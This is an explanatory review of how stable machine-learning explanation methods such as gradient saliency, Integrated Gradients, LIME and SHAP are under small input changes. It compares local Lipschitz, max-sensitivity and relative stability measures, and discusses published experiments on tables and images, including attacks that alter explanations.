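# Stability of explanations under small input changes: continuity tests for tables and images, and their alternatives for text

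## What it means for an explanation to be stable

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of the model's output on that input. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores the importance of each feature of the input, such as a table column, a pixel, or a word. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs that receive the same prediction. Researchers have proposed many tests of stability, most of them designed for tables and images, and the tests do not all measure the same thing.

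Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give an example of an unstable explanation in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They took a picture of a dog and searched for a slightly altered copy whose explanation would differ as much as possible from the original's. The copy they found looks almost identical to the original, and the image classifier labelled both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. Yet the two saliency maps, which mark the pixels that count most towards the label, looked very different.

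A user who sees only one of these maps cannot know that an invisible change to the photograph would have produced the other. Instability also causes a practical problem for auditors. Suppose a lending model refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds, and the attribution ranks postcode first for one and near the bottom for the other. Whether an auditor reports that the model relies on postcodes then depends on which applicant's file they examined. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a more general reason for concern. People want to use an explanation as a simple stand-in for the complicated model in neighbouring cases, and they can do so only if the explanation stays roughly constant across those cases.

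None of this proves that the maps of the dog were wrong. Identifying what went wrong, if anything did, requires knowing how the maps were produced.

### The explanation methods

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradient saliency to image classifiers. The method takes the derivative of the model's score for the class under examination with respect to each pixel, so a pixel ranks high if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. It is fast because a single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, but it needs access to the model's internals. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the corresponding feature. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how setting the input to zero would change the output.

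Both methods look at the slope of the model at one point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a model whose output rises steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the move from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (a black image, say), walks in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

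$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_t)\,dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the score with respect to feature $i$. The attributions add up exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. It again needs access to the model's internals, and someone has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature an attribution of one half, whereas the baseline $(1,0)$ gives the whole attribution to the second feature.

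SmoothGrad is mainly an addition to other explanation methods. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes making many copies of an image, adding a little random noise to each, computing a map for every copy and averaging the maps. This requires the same access to the model as the underlying method, usually to its gradients.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP don't need access to the model's internals, since they only feed it altered inputs and record its outputs. Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find which parts of a scene matter to a classifier. For text or tables, occlusion leaves out one word or one column at a time, so it is also called leave one out.

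LIME draws many random masks, which are lists of zeros and ones marking which features are hidden from the model and which are kept. It runs the model on the masked inputs and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

SHAP takes its definition of importance from game theory. Imagine revealing the features to the model one after another, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment when that feature appears. An exact calculation for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey put out of reach, in general, beyond about 20 features. The version of SHAP for arbitrary models, KernelSHAP, therefore works from a sample of masks, like LIME, but with weights chosen so that the fitted coefficients approximate the Shapley values.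 (A variant for decision trees computes them exactly, by using the structure of the trees.)

### Explanations as functions of the input

Once we fix the model and the settings of the explanation method, the method is a function that maps a vector of feature values $x$ to a vector of importances $\phi(x)$. We can then use the mathematics of continuity to ask how much $\phi(x)$ changes when $x$ changes a little.

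The function $\phi$ is continuous at $x$ if one can keep the change in the explanation as small as one likes by keeping the change in the input small enough. Continuity sets no limit on the rate of change, however, and a continuous explanation may still swing wildly over a distance too small to matter to anyone. The Lipschitz condition adds the limit. It requires a single number $L$ such that, for all pairs of inputs,

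$$\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In words, the explanation may change at most $L$ times as much as the input does. Every function that meets this condition is continuous, but the converse fails.

The one-variable model above shows the difference between passing and failing. Its gradient is 1 everywhere to the left of $x=1$ and 0 everywhere to the right. For the inputs 0.99 and 1.01, the outputs are close, at 0.99 and 1, but the saliency drops from 1 to 0, which is 50 times the change in the input. For 0.999 and 1.001 the ratio is 500. It grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other, so no value of $L$ is large enough. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns 0.99 and 1 for the first pair, and $L=1$ is enough for this model. Sarpong and Commey report that raw gradient saliency satisfies neither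 condition in practice.

Requiring one $L$ over the whole input space is stricter than most users need, since the explanation for an image of a dog need not resemble the explanation for an image of a fire engine. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a small neighbourhood of one input.

A low constant does not by itself make a method good. A method that returned the same importances for every input would have $L=0$ but would be useless, because it would lack faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in *Unifying VXAI*, a framework for evaluating explanations that draws on 362 publications, and treat faithfulness as the foundation for the other qualities.

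All of this requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. Rows of numbers and grids of pixels already allow this, but text must first be converted to numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. Gradients and distances can be computed for embeddings, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the all-zero embedding as a baseline for text. But a writer can only swap one word for another, and a point a hundredth of the way between two embeddings is normally not a word, so the continuity test is hard to apply to text.

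### Why an explanation changes

Two similar inputs can receive different attributions by chance. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can disagree. Running the method several times on one input, before comparing two, shows how much the results vary from sampling alone. Drawing more samples reduces this variation, but slowly. When Shapley values are estimated from randomly drawn orderings, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Gradient saliency uses no sampling, so chance cannot explain the difference between the two maps of the dog.

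The model itself may also behave differently at the two inputs, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input $(1,3)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley value gives each number one half. With the same baseline, if the input changes from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$, the output stays at 1 and the Shapley values stay at one half each. Integrated Gradients, however, moves all the credit from the first number to the second, a change about a hundred times as large as the change in the input.

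Integrated Gradients fails the Lipschitz condition badly here, but the reversal in its attributions reflects a real change in which number determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". A stability test cannot settle the matter because it measures only how much the explanation changed, not whether the change was justified.

The purpose of an explanation determines how much of the model's own instability it should reflect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that responds partly to the object and partly to background noise, though the noise matters only for some pictures. An engineer looking for faults wants to see the noisy pixels, but someone who wants to learn about the objects themselves needs the features that the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood of similar inputs. For that second purpose,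 they argue, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

Finally, the explanation may change because of the method, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests for this by adding a constant to the input and adjusting the first layer of the network to cancel it, so that every later step of the computation stays the same. For example, the model $f(x)=2x$ outputs 2 at $x=1$, and gradient times input is also 2. Adding 10 to the input makes it 11, and the adjusted model is $2x-20$. The output is still 2, but gradient times input is now 22. The plain gradient is 2 in both versions. Averaging gradient-times-input maps with SmoothGrad does not remove this sensitivity, because the maps being averaged already have it.

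In a real network the last two causes are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, formal requirements on a method, because no empirical evaluation they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the method. In the dog example, the derivatives behind the two saliency maps are exact, so the slope of the model did differ between the two photographs, but this does not show that the classifier recognised the dog by different parts of its body.

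### Holding the prediction fixed

Most tests compare explanations only where the prediction has stayed the same, because a changed prediction is the most obvious legitimate reason for an explanation to change. If a small alteration makes the classifier label a bull mastiff as a boxer, the explanation should change too. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of 361 papers, therefore repeat the advice to check the model's output before measuring how similar two explanations are.

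The tests differ in how strictly they require the prediction to stay the same. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, some require only the same label, while others also require similar scores. The looser version accepts a pair of inputs even if the model's confidence falls from 95% to 51%, which few people would call the same behaviour. A model can also produce identical scores for different reasons, as the two-number model did when it output exactly 1 on both inputs. An explanation that changes while the prediction stays fixed is therefore more suspect, but not necessarily wrong.

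### Names for the property

The terminology is inconsistent. Nauta and colleagues use *continuity* for the requirement that similar inputs have similar explanations, and *consistency* for the requirement that identical inputs have identical ones. They list *stability*, *sensitivity* and *robustness* as other names for what a continuity test measures. Dembinsky and colleagues also choose *continuity*, to avoid confusion with model robustness, which concerns predictions. But they use the term more broadly, to also cover resistance to deliberate manipulation, including manipulation of the model's parameters.

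The two reviews define consistency differently. Nauta and colleagues extend it to different models, so two models that give the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues restrict it to repeated runs on the same model and input, arguing that different models can reach the same prediction by entirely different reasoning.

*Sensitivity* is the most misleading of these words. It can mean instability, which is a fault, but Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property, the guarantee that a feature gets a non-zero attribution if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the prediction differs too. It is simplest to use *stability* for the general property and *continuity criterion* only for a test that treats the explanation as a mathematical function and bounds how fast it may change.

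### Worst case and average case

Two tests of the same property can still give opposite results, depending on how they choose the altered inputs. A worst-case test searches for the permitted change that alters the explanation most. The photograph of the dog came from such a search. An average-case test applies random or everyday changes and averages the effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added random noise to a handwritten digit. The classifier's confidence hardly changed, but the explanations varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion.

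If one small input change in ten thousand overturns an explanation, it will barely affect an average over all the changes, but a thorough search for the worst case will find it. Which measure matters depends on where the changes come from. The average is more relevant when they are accidental, as with dust on a scanner. The worst case matters more when someone might choose them deliberately, such as a company that wants its lending model to appear harmless. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have stopped too early.

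## The local Lipschitz test on tables and images

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the second photograph of the dog with a test that works for any attribution method on tables or images. Given an input $x_i$, they search its neighbourhood for the input $x_j$ that changes the explanation most relative to the distance between the two:

$$\hat{L}(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}$$

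Here $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. (The paper prints "argmax" in place of "max". Taken literally, that would give the neighbour itself, but the results in the paper are ratios.)

Suppose two loan records lie 0.01 apart, and the attributions for their two columns are $(0.60, 0.10)$ and $(0.20, 0.50)$. The attributions differ by 0.40 in each column, so the distance between the explanations is $\sqrt{0.40^2+0.40^2}\approx 0.57$. Dividing this distance by 0.01 gives a ratio of about 57. If no other neighbour gives a higher ratio, this is the first record's test result.

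In the formal definition behind the test, both the size of the neighbourhood and the constant $L$ may vary from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) also argue for this local version in a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Real data often occupy irregularly shaped regions of the input space, so one bound for all of them may be too strict.

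### Searching for the worst neighbour

The maximum ratio is hard to find. Most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so the search cannot follow a gradient towards higher ratios, and every new neighbour requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour. They allow 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

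They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and, for convenience, replace the ball with a box in which each feature may move independently by up to 0.1. The difference is small for a table with few columns but large for an image. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so the corners of the box lie $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from the centre, 28 times as far as the edge of the ball.

The true maximum ratio is at least as high as the one the search finds, so the smaller budget for LIME and SHAP tends to make them look more stable than they are. Their random sampling makes them look less stable. If two runs of LIME on the same record differ by 0.05 through chance alone, then comparing that record with a neighbour 0.001 away produces a ratio of about 50. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report how much the explanations vary between repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the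 instability they measured in these two methods is due to chance.

### The experiments

The first experiment used small synthetic datasets with two columns. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied considerably between close neighbours, and the two methods often contradicted each other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then trained random forests on tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, and tested LIME and SHAP on them. In the Boston housing data, they found two almost identical records with very different attributions. Random forests are a difficult case for this test because they average many decision trees, each of which splits the data at fixed thresholds. The forest's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. If the attributions jump by 0.1 at some threshold, a record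 0.05 away from it gets a ratio of 2, and a record 0.001 away gets a ratio of 100. A high score may therefore mean only that the record lies close to a threshold.

On MNIST they could compare all seven methods, using a neural network and 100 digits. Small changes to the image significantly affected the explanations from every method, and LIME's most of all, since it scores whole patches of pixels. They concluded that methods that only query the model are more prone to instability than gradient-based methods.

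The search took too much computation to run on many photographs, so they ran it on only a few, including the one of the dog. That example proves that such failures exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

For one dataset they needed a different version of the test. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which American courts have used in bail decisions, and the public data about it consist of categories. A defendant cannot have 0.03 more of a category, so searching a continuous neighbourhood makes little sense. Instead, they compared each record only with other records in the test set $X$:

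$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in X,\;0<\|x_i-x_j\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}$$

They applied this to a logistic regression and about 600 test records, and showed the pair with the largest ratio in the whole set, which is therefore not a typical pair.

This version takes little compute and compares only real cases. But it is weaker, because it can find instability only where two records lie close together, and a record without neighbours gets no score. The result also depends on how the analyst turns categories into numbers. If each category becomes a column of zeros and ones, two people who differ in a single category are at least 1 apart, ten times the radius that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used.

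### The ratio has units

The ratio has units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it unitless. They say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare explanation methods with each other, but the units affect this comparison.

Suppose the two loan records differ only in income, which the lender records in units of £100,000, so a difference of 0.01 stands for £1,000. If the lender switches to units of £1,000 and adjusts the model so that every applicant gets the same score as before, the distance between the records rises from 0.01 to 1. The Shapley values stay the same because they are in units of the model's output, so the ratio falls from 57 to 0.57.

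Gradients behave differently because they measure the effect of one unit of income, and an extra £1,000 has a hundredth of the effect of an extra £100,000. If the attributions in the example were gradients, those for income would shrink from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.006 and 0.002, and the ratio would fall to 0.40. Two methods that tied at 57 now score 0.57 and 0.40, although the model and the applicants are the same.

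Analysts can standardise every column first so that all the methods follow one convention, but a difference between two methods' ratios may still have nothing to do with stability as a user would understand it. For the linear model $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$, the gradient is $(3,1)$ everywhere, so gradient saliency has a ratio of 0. The Shapley value of the first feature is three times the feature's difference from its average, so SHAP has a ratio of up to 3. Both methods describe the model perfectly, and neither explanation would change in a way that surprised a user.

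### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the largest ratio within the same radius, so a method that does well on the local Lipschitz test also has a low max-sensitivity. However, a method with a low max-sensitivity can still do badly on the Lipschitz test. For the one-variable model that rises steadily until $x=1$ and then stays flat, the ratio for gradient saliency can grow without limit near the bend, but the max-sensitivity is never more than 1. Many neural networks consist of simple units with this kind of bend (ReLUs), so Yeh and colleagues consider max-sensitivity easier to estimate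 reliably. They estimate it from random neighbours, which is a much less thorough search than the one used for the dog.

The drawback is that max-sensitivity ignores how far the input moved. A change of 0.57 in the explanation counts the same whether the neighbour is 0.01 away or at the edge of the radius, so the score depends heavily on the choice of $r$. It also depends on the scale of the attributions. If a method reports percentages instead of fractions, its max-sensitivity is a hundred times as high.

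In Yeh and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, gradient times input had a max-sensitivity of 0.56, Integrated Gradients 0.47 and KernelSHAP 0.35. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 1.15, 1.08 and 0.93. KernelSHAP was the most stable of the three on both, whereas the 2018 experiments had found methods of its kind less stable than gradient methods. The two sets of experiments differed in their measures, models and ways of choosing neighbours, any of which could explain the disagreement.

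### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, keep the ratio but replace absolute changes in the explanation with percentage changes, so that methods with different scales become comparable. They define three measures, which differ in what they divide by. Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input:

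$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in $\mathcal{L}(x)$, the values inside the model at some chosen layer:

$$\mathrm{RRS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}(x')}{\mathcal{L}(x)}\right\|,\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

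Relative output stability divides by the absolute change in the logits $h(x)$, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The fractions inside the bars are computed feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation. All three measures use only neighbours with the same predicted class. Agarwal and colleagues also include this condition when they print the 2018 formula, but the original does not have it.

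The second and third measures allow for models that give two similar inputs the same label for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network trained on two classes of points arranged in circles. Some slightly altered points kept their label, but their representations inside the network were more like those of the other class. If the explanation changes sharply for such a point, dividing by the change inside the network reduces the penalty.

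Using percentage changes makes the ratio independent of units but creates other problems. Suppose the incomes in the two loan records are 0.50 and 0.51 and the other column is the same. The attributions change by 67% and 400%, the input changes by 2%, and the ratio is about 203. It stays at 203 if the lender records income in units of £1,000 instead of £100,000. But if we start from the second record and treat the first as its neighbour, the ratio is about 110. Most of the 203 comes from the attribution that started at 0.10, because dividing by such a small value makes the percentage change large. An attribution of exactly zero makes the percentage undefined, and the formula has no safeguard for that. Standardising a column can cause the same problem in the denominator, because it turns an average value into zero.

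Agarwal and colleagues also derive an upper bound for the first measure in terms of the second. Their proof multiplies the norm of $x$ by the norm of the vector of percentage changes and treats the result as the distance between $x$ and $x'$. This is correct when $x$ is a single number but generally not when it has several entries, so the proof does not establish the bound for ordinary tables, although the bound held in all their experiments.

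These experiments used German credit records, COMPAS, and the Adult dataset on US incomes, all of which are tables. For each of 100 test records, they generated 50 altered copies by adding a little noise to numerical columns and occasionally flipping binary ones. No method was completely stable. On the representation and output measures, SmoothGrad outperformed the other methods by an average of 12.7%.

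A later comparison suggests that the choice of measure can determine which method ranks first. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked 17 explanation methods on three image datasets and three model architectures. The table shows some of their ranks, where 1 is the most stable. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines.

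| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Gradient saliency | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

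The first two measures nearly agree, as do the three relative measures, but the two groups rank most methods very differently. Integrated Gradients ranks as the most stable method under the first group, and Expected Gradients does under the second.

The differences in rank are more likely to come from the switch to percentages than from how the measures define similar inputs. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German research centre DFKI groups all five measures under one heading and treats the definition of similar inputs as the main difference between them. But Klein and colleagues got almost the same ranks whether they divided by the change in the input, the output or the representation. If most pixels in a map score close to zero, tiny absolute changes become huge percentages. In Klein and colleagues' measurements, the four methods with the most concentrated maps, which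 include Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, all rank between 11th and 15th on the relative measures, while Expected Gradients has the most diffuse maps and ranks first.

LIME and KernelSHAP do badly on all five measures, but Klein and colleagues gave each method only ten masks per image, far fewer than the number of patches to be scored, so chance could account for much of the variation. They also drew only five altered copies of each image for the local Lipschitz test and ten for the others.

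### Records that nobody could have

All the tests that add noise to a table also create many records that could not exist, such as a person who has 2.04 children or has been employed for longer than they have been alive. Some tests alter the data far more. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes Pawlicki's evaluation of SHAP, which shuffled values at random and inserted medians. Either change can break the relationships between columns.

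The model has learned nothing about such records, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. If the explanation changes too, that is weak evidence about the explanations real applicants will receive.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, propose a way to stay closer to the data. They group the available records into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its medoid, the most central real record in it. To alter a record, they find its cluster, choose one of the five nearest other medoids at random, and move the record a small step towards it:

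$$\tilde{x}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,x^{M}$$

By default, the step $\alpha$ averages 5% of the way to the medoid. A categorical column takes the medoid's value with a probability of 5%. Altered records whose predicted class has changed are discarded, and the settings are adjusted so that at least 95% of the altered records remain.

A step towards a real record preserves some of the relationships between columns. If total debt is the sum of two smaller debts in both records, it is also their sum at any point between them. Other relationships can break, particularly where the method copies one category but not a related one.

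Vascotto and colleagues also replace the ratio. They rank the features by importance before and after the change, calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, and average it over about 100 altered copies. Ranks have no units, so rescaling the attributions makes no difference. However, because the score is an average, it would miss a rare but drastic failure. They also state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but Spearman's correlation can be negative, as in the loan example, where the two columns swap places and the correlation is −1.

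To find out whether the score means anything, they trained three neural networks on each of eight tables. They reasoned that if the networks disagree about a record, it probably lies in an unstable region and should have a low score. They measured how well the score separated the two kinds of records with the area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for their preferred combination of explanation methods were mixed:

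| Dataset | Steps towards medoids | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Adult | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Home equity loans | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Beans | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ocean | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| White wine | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The three networks never disagreed on the eighth table, which covers mushrooms, so the comparison was impossible there. Staying near the data helped on most of the other tables, but random noise worked considerably better on Adult. The check is also indirect, because three networks can agree about a record while the explanation of each one is unstable.

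### Security classifiers in 2026

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the stability of SHAP in security, where analysts use it to decide which alerts to investigate and why, and attackers have a motive to mislead them. The study tested random forests and XGBoost on one table of phishing websites and three of network traffic. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. SHAP can compute its values for both kinds of model without random sampling, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results.

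Rajhans and Khawarev altered the records with ZOO, an attack that changes one column at a time to estimate which direction will harm the prediction. They let each column move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Against XGBoost on the phishing data, the attack only lowered accuracy from 0.981 to an average of 0.980, but the attributions still drifted substantially.

To summarise the drift they define an Explainability Stability Index. Let $\bar{D}(\epsilon)$ be the average change in the attributions when each column may move by up to $\epsilon$:

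$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar{D}(\epsilon)}{\bar{D}(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon$$

The index is 0.5 if the drift grows linearly and 0 if it reaches its full size immediately. Random forests scored between 0.14 and 0.29 on the four tables, and XGBoost scored between 0.06 and 0.16. These values are well below 0.5, so most of the drift occurred with very small changes to the records.

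The index divides by the drift at the maximum budget, so it does not measure how large the drift is. This reversed the ranking on HIKARI-2021, a table of encrypted traffic. Under a different attack, based on random search, XGBoost scored 0.176 and the random forest 0.093, although XGBoost's attributions had moved about ten times as far. XGBoost's attributions moved gradually, while the random forest's small drift had reached 86% of its maximum after the first step. The factor of ten is also hard to interpret, because the SHAP values were in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest.

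In the main run, random forests had the higher index under ZOO on all four tables, but when the experiment was repeated with five random seeds, this held in all five runs on only one table, in four on each of two others, and in three on the last. The more robust finding is that stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations.

Rajhans and Khawarev did not restrict the attack to records that could occur in practice. In network traffic, the number of bytes depends on the number and size of the packets, so changing each column separately can produce records that no real connection would generate. The phishing results are more realistic in this respect, because attackers build their own pages and can choose most of the features freely.

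### Unstable models

A more fundamental objection to all of these tests is that if the model behaves erratically around some input, a faithful explanation should be erratic too. Penalising that explanation favours methods that hide the model's erratic behaviour. Yeh and colleagues make a related point about gradients. A gradient measures the model's sensitivity, which can change much faster than its output, so some instability is inherent in measuring sensitivity.

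Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reply that an engineer looking for faults needs to see the erratic parts, while someone studying the subject matter does not. This is reasonable, but it does not make the ratio a valid test of quality, because the same score of 57 could be a defect for one user and useful information for the other. Sarpong and Commey distinguish more precisely between an explanation that is faithful to the model at one exact point and one that is faithful on average over a neighbourhood. These two aims can conflict, and stability fits well with the second.

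The relative measures are meant to separate the model's instability from the method's, but they only partly succeed. For the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients can move all the credit from one number to the other while the output stays the same. Relative output stability would divide this change by almost zero and indicate an extreme failure, even though a different number now determines the output. Relative representation stability could do better, but only if the layer the analyst chose reflects the switch.

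The companion paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoids the conflict by making the model itself more stable. Their self-explaining networks compute a prediction from a small number of concepts $h(x)$, such as the diagonal strokes in a handwritten 7, each multiplied by a coefficient:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The coefficients $\theta_i(x)$ serve as the explanation. They may vary from one input to another, but only slowly, and the distance that counts is the distance between concepts instead of pixels:

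$$\|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\|\le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|$$

During training, a penalty pushes the network to behave near each input like a linear model with those coefficients. A larger penalty makes explanations more stable but may reduce accuracy, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their networks performed about as well as ordinary ones. An auditor can't use this approach to explain a model that has already been trained.

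## Why image explanations jump, and what smoothing guarantees

The search that produced the second photograph of the dog was too slow for more than a few images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already used a faster one. They calculated whether to raise or lower each pixel value to alter the explanation most, made a small change in that direction, and repeated this 300 times. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice, and the predicted label had to stay the same.

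They attacked explanations of a small network called SqueezeNet on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The explanations were maps of pixel importance from gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity in the network with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. One attack lowered the importance of the highest-ranked pixels. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raised the importance of a region the attacker picked. The third attack shifted the focus of all three maps from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture as a trailer truck.

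Even random changes to an image had a large effect on its explanation. When every pixel's value was raised or lowered by 8 at random, an average of fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more, without significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

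The 30% figure overstates what a viewer would notice. A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so the top 1,000 are about 2% of the image. A pixel also counts as lost even if the one right next to it takes its place in the top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The deliberate attacks are stronger evidence of instability because they moved the highlighted area.

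### Kinks and curvature

Each step of the attack is computed from the derivative of the saliency map with respect to the pixels. In a network built from ReLUs, that derivative is zero almost everywhere. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so as long as the same units stay active, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. The space of images therefore divides into regions, each with a single saliency map, and the map jumps when an image crosses from one region into another. To get a usable derivative, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search. The altered images they found also worked against the original network.

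Integrated Gradients changes more gradually because it averages the gradients along a line. If the image changes slightly, the share of the line in each region usually changes only slightly. The exception is a line that runs along a boundary. This caused the problem with the model that returns the smaller of two numbers, where the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies exactly on the boundary between the two regions.

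Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why large images are especially vulnerable. For a smooth model, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They apply this to a simple model $g(w\cdot x)$, which puts a weighted sum of the pixels through one curved function. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient is

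$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and the vector $w$ has length 1, this sum is $\sqrt{d}$. That gives 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32, so the same step per pixel has seven times the effect on the larger image. In their experiments the CIFAR-10 explanations were indeed harder to attack.

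In the simple model, however, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking and the displayed map would look the same. An attack can reorder the pixels only if the network has several units with different weights.

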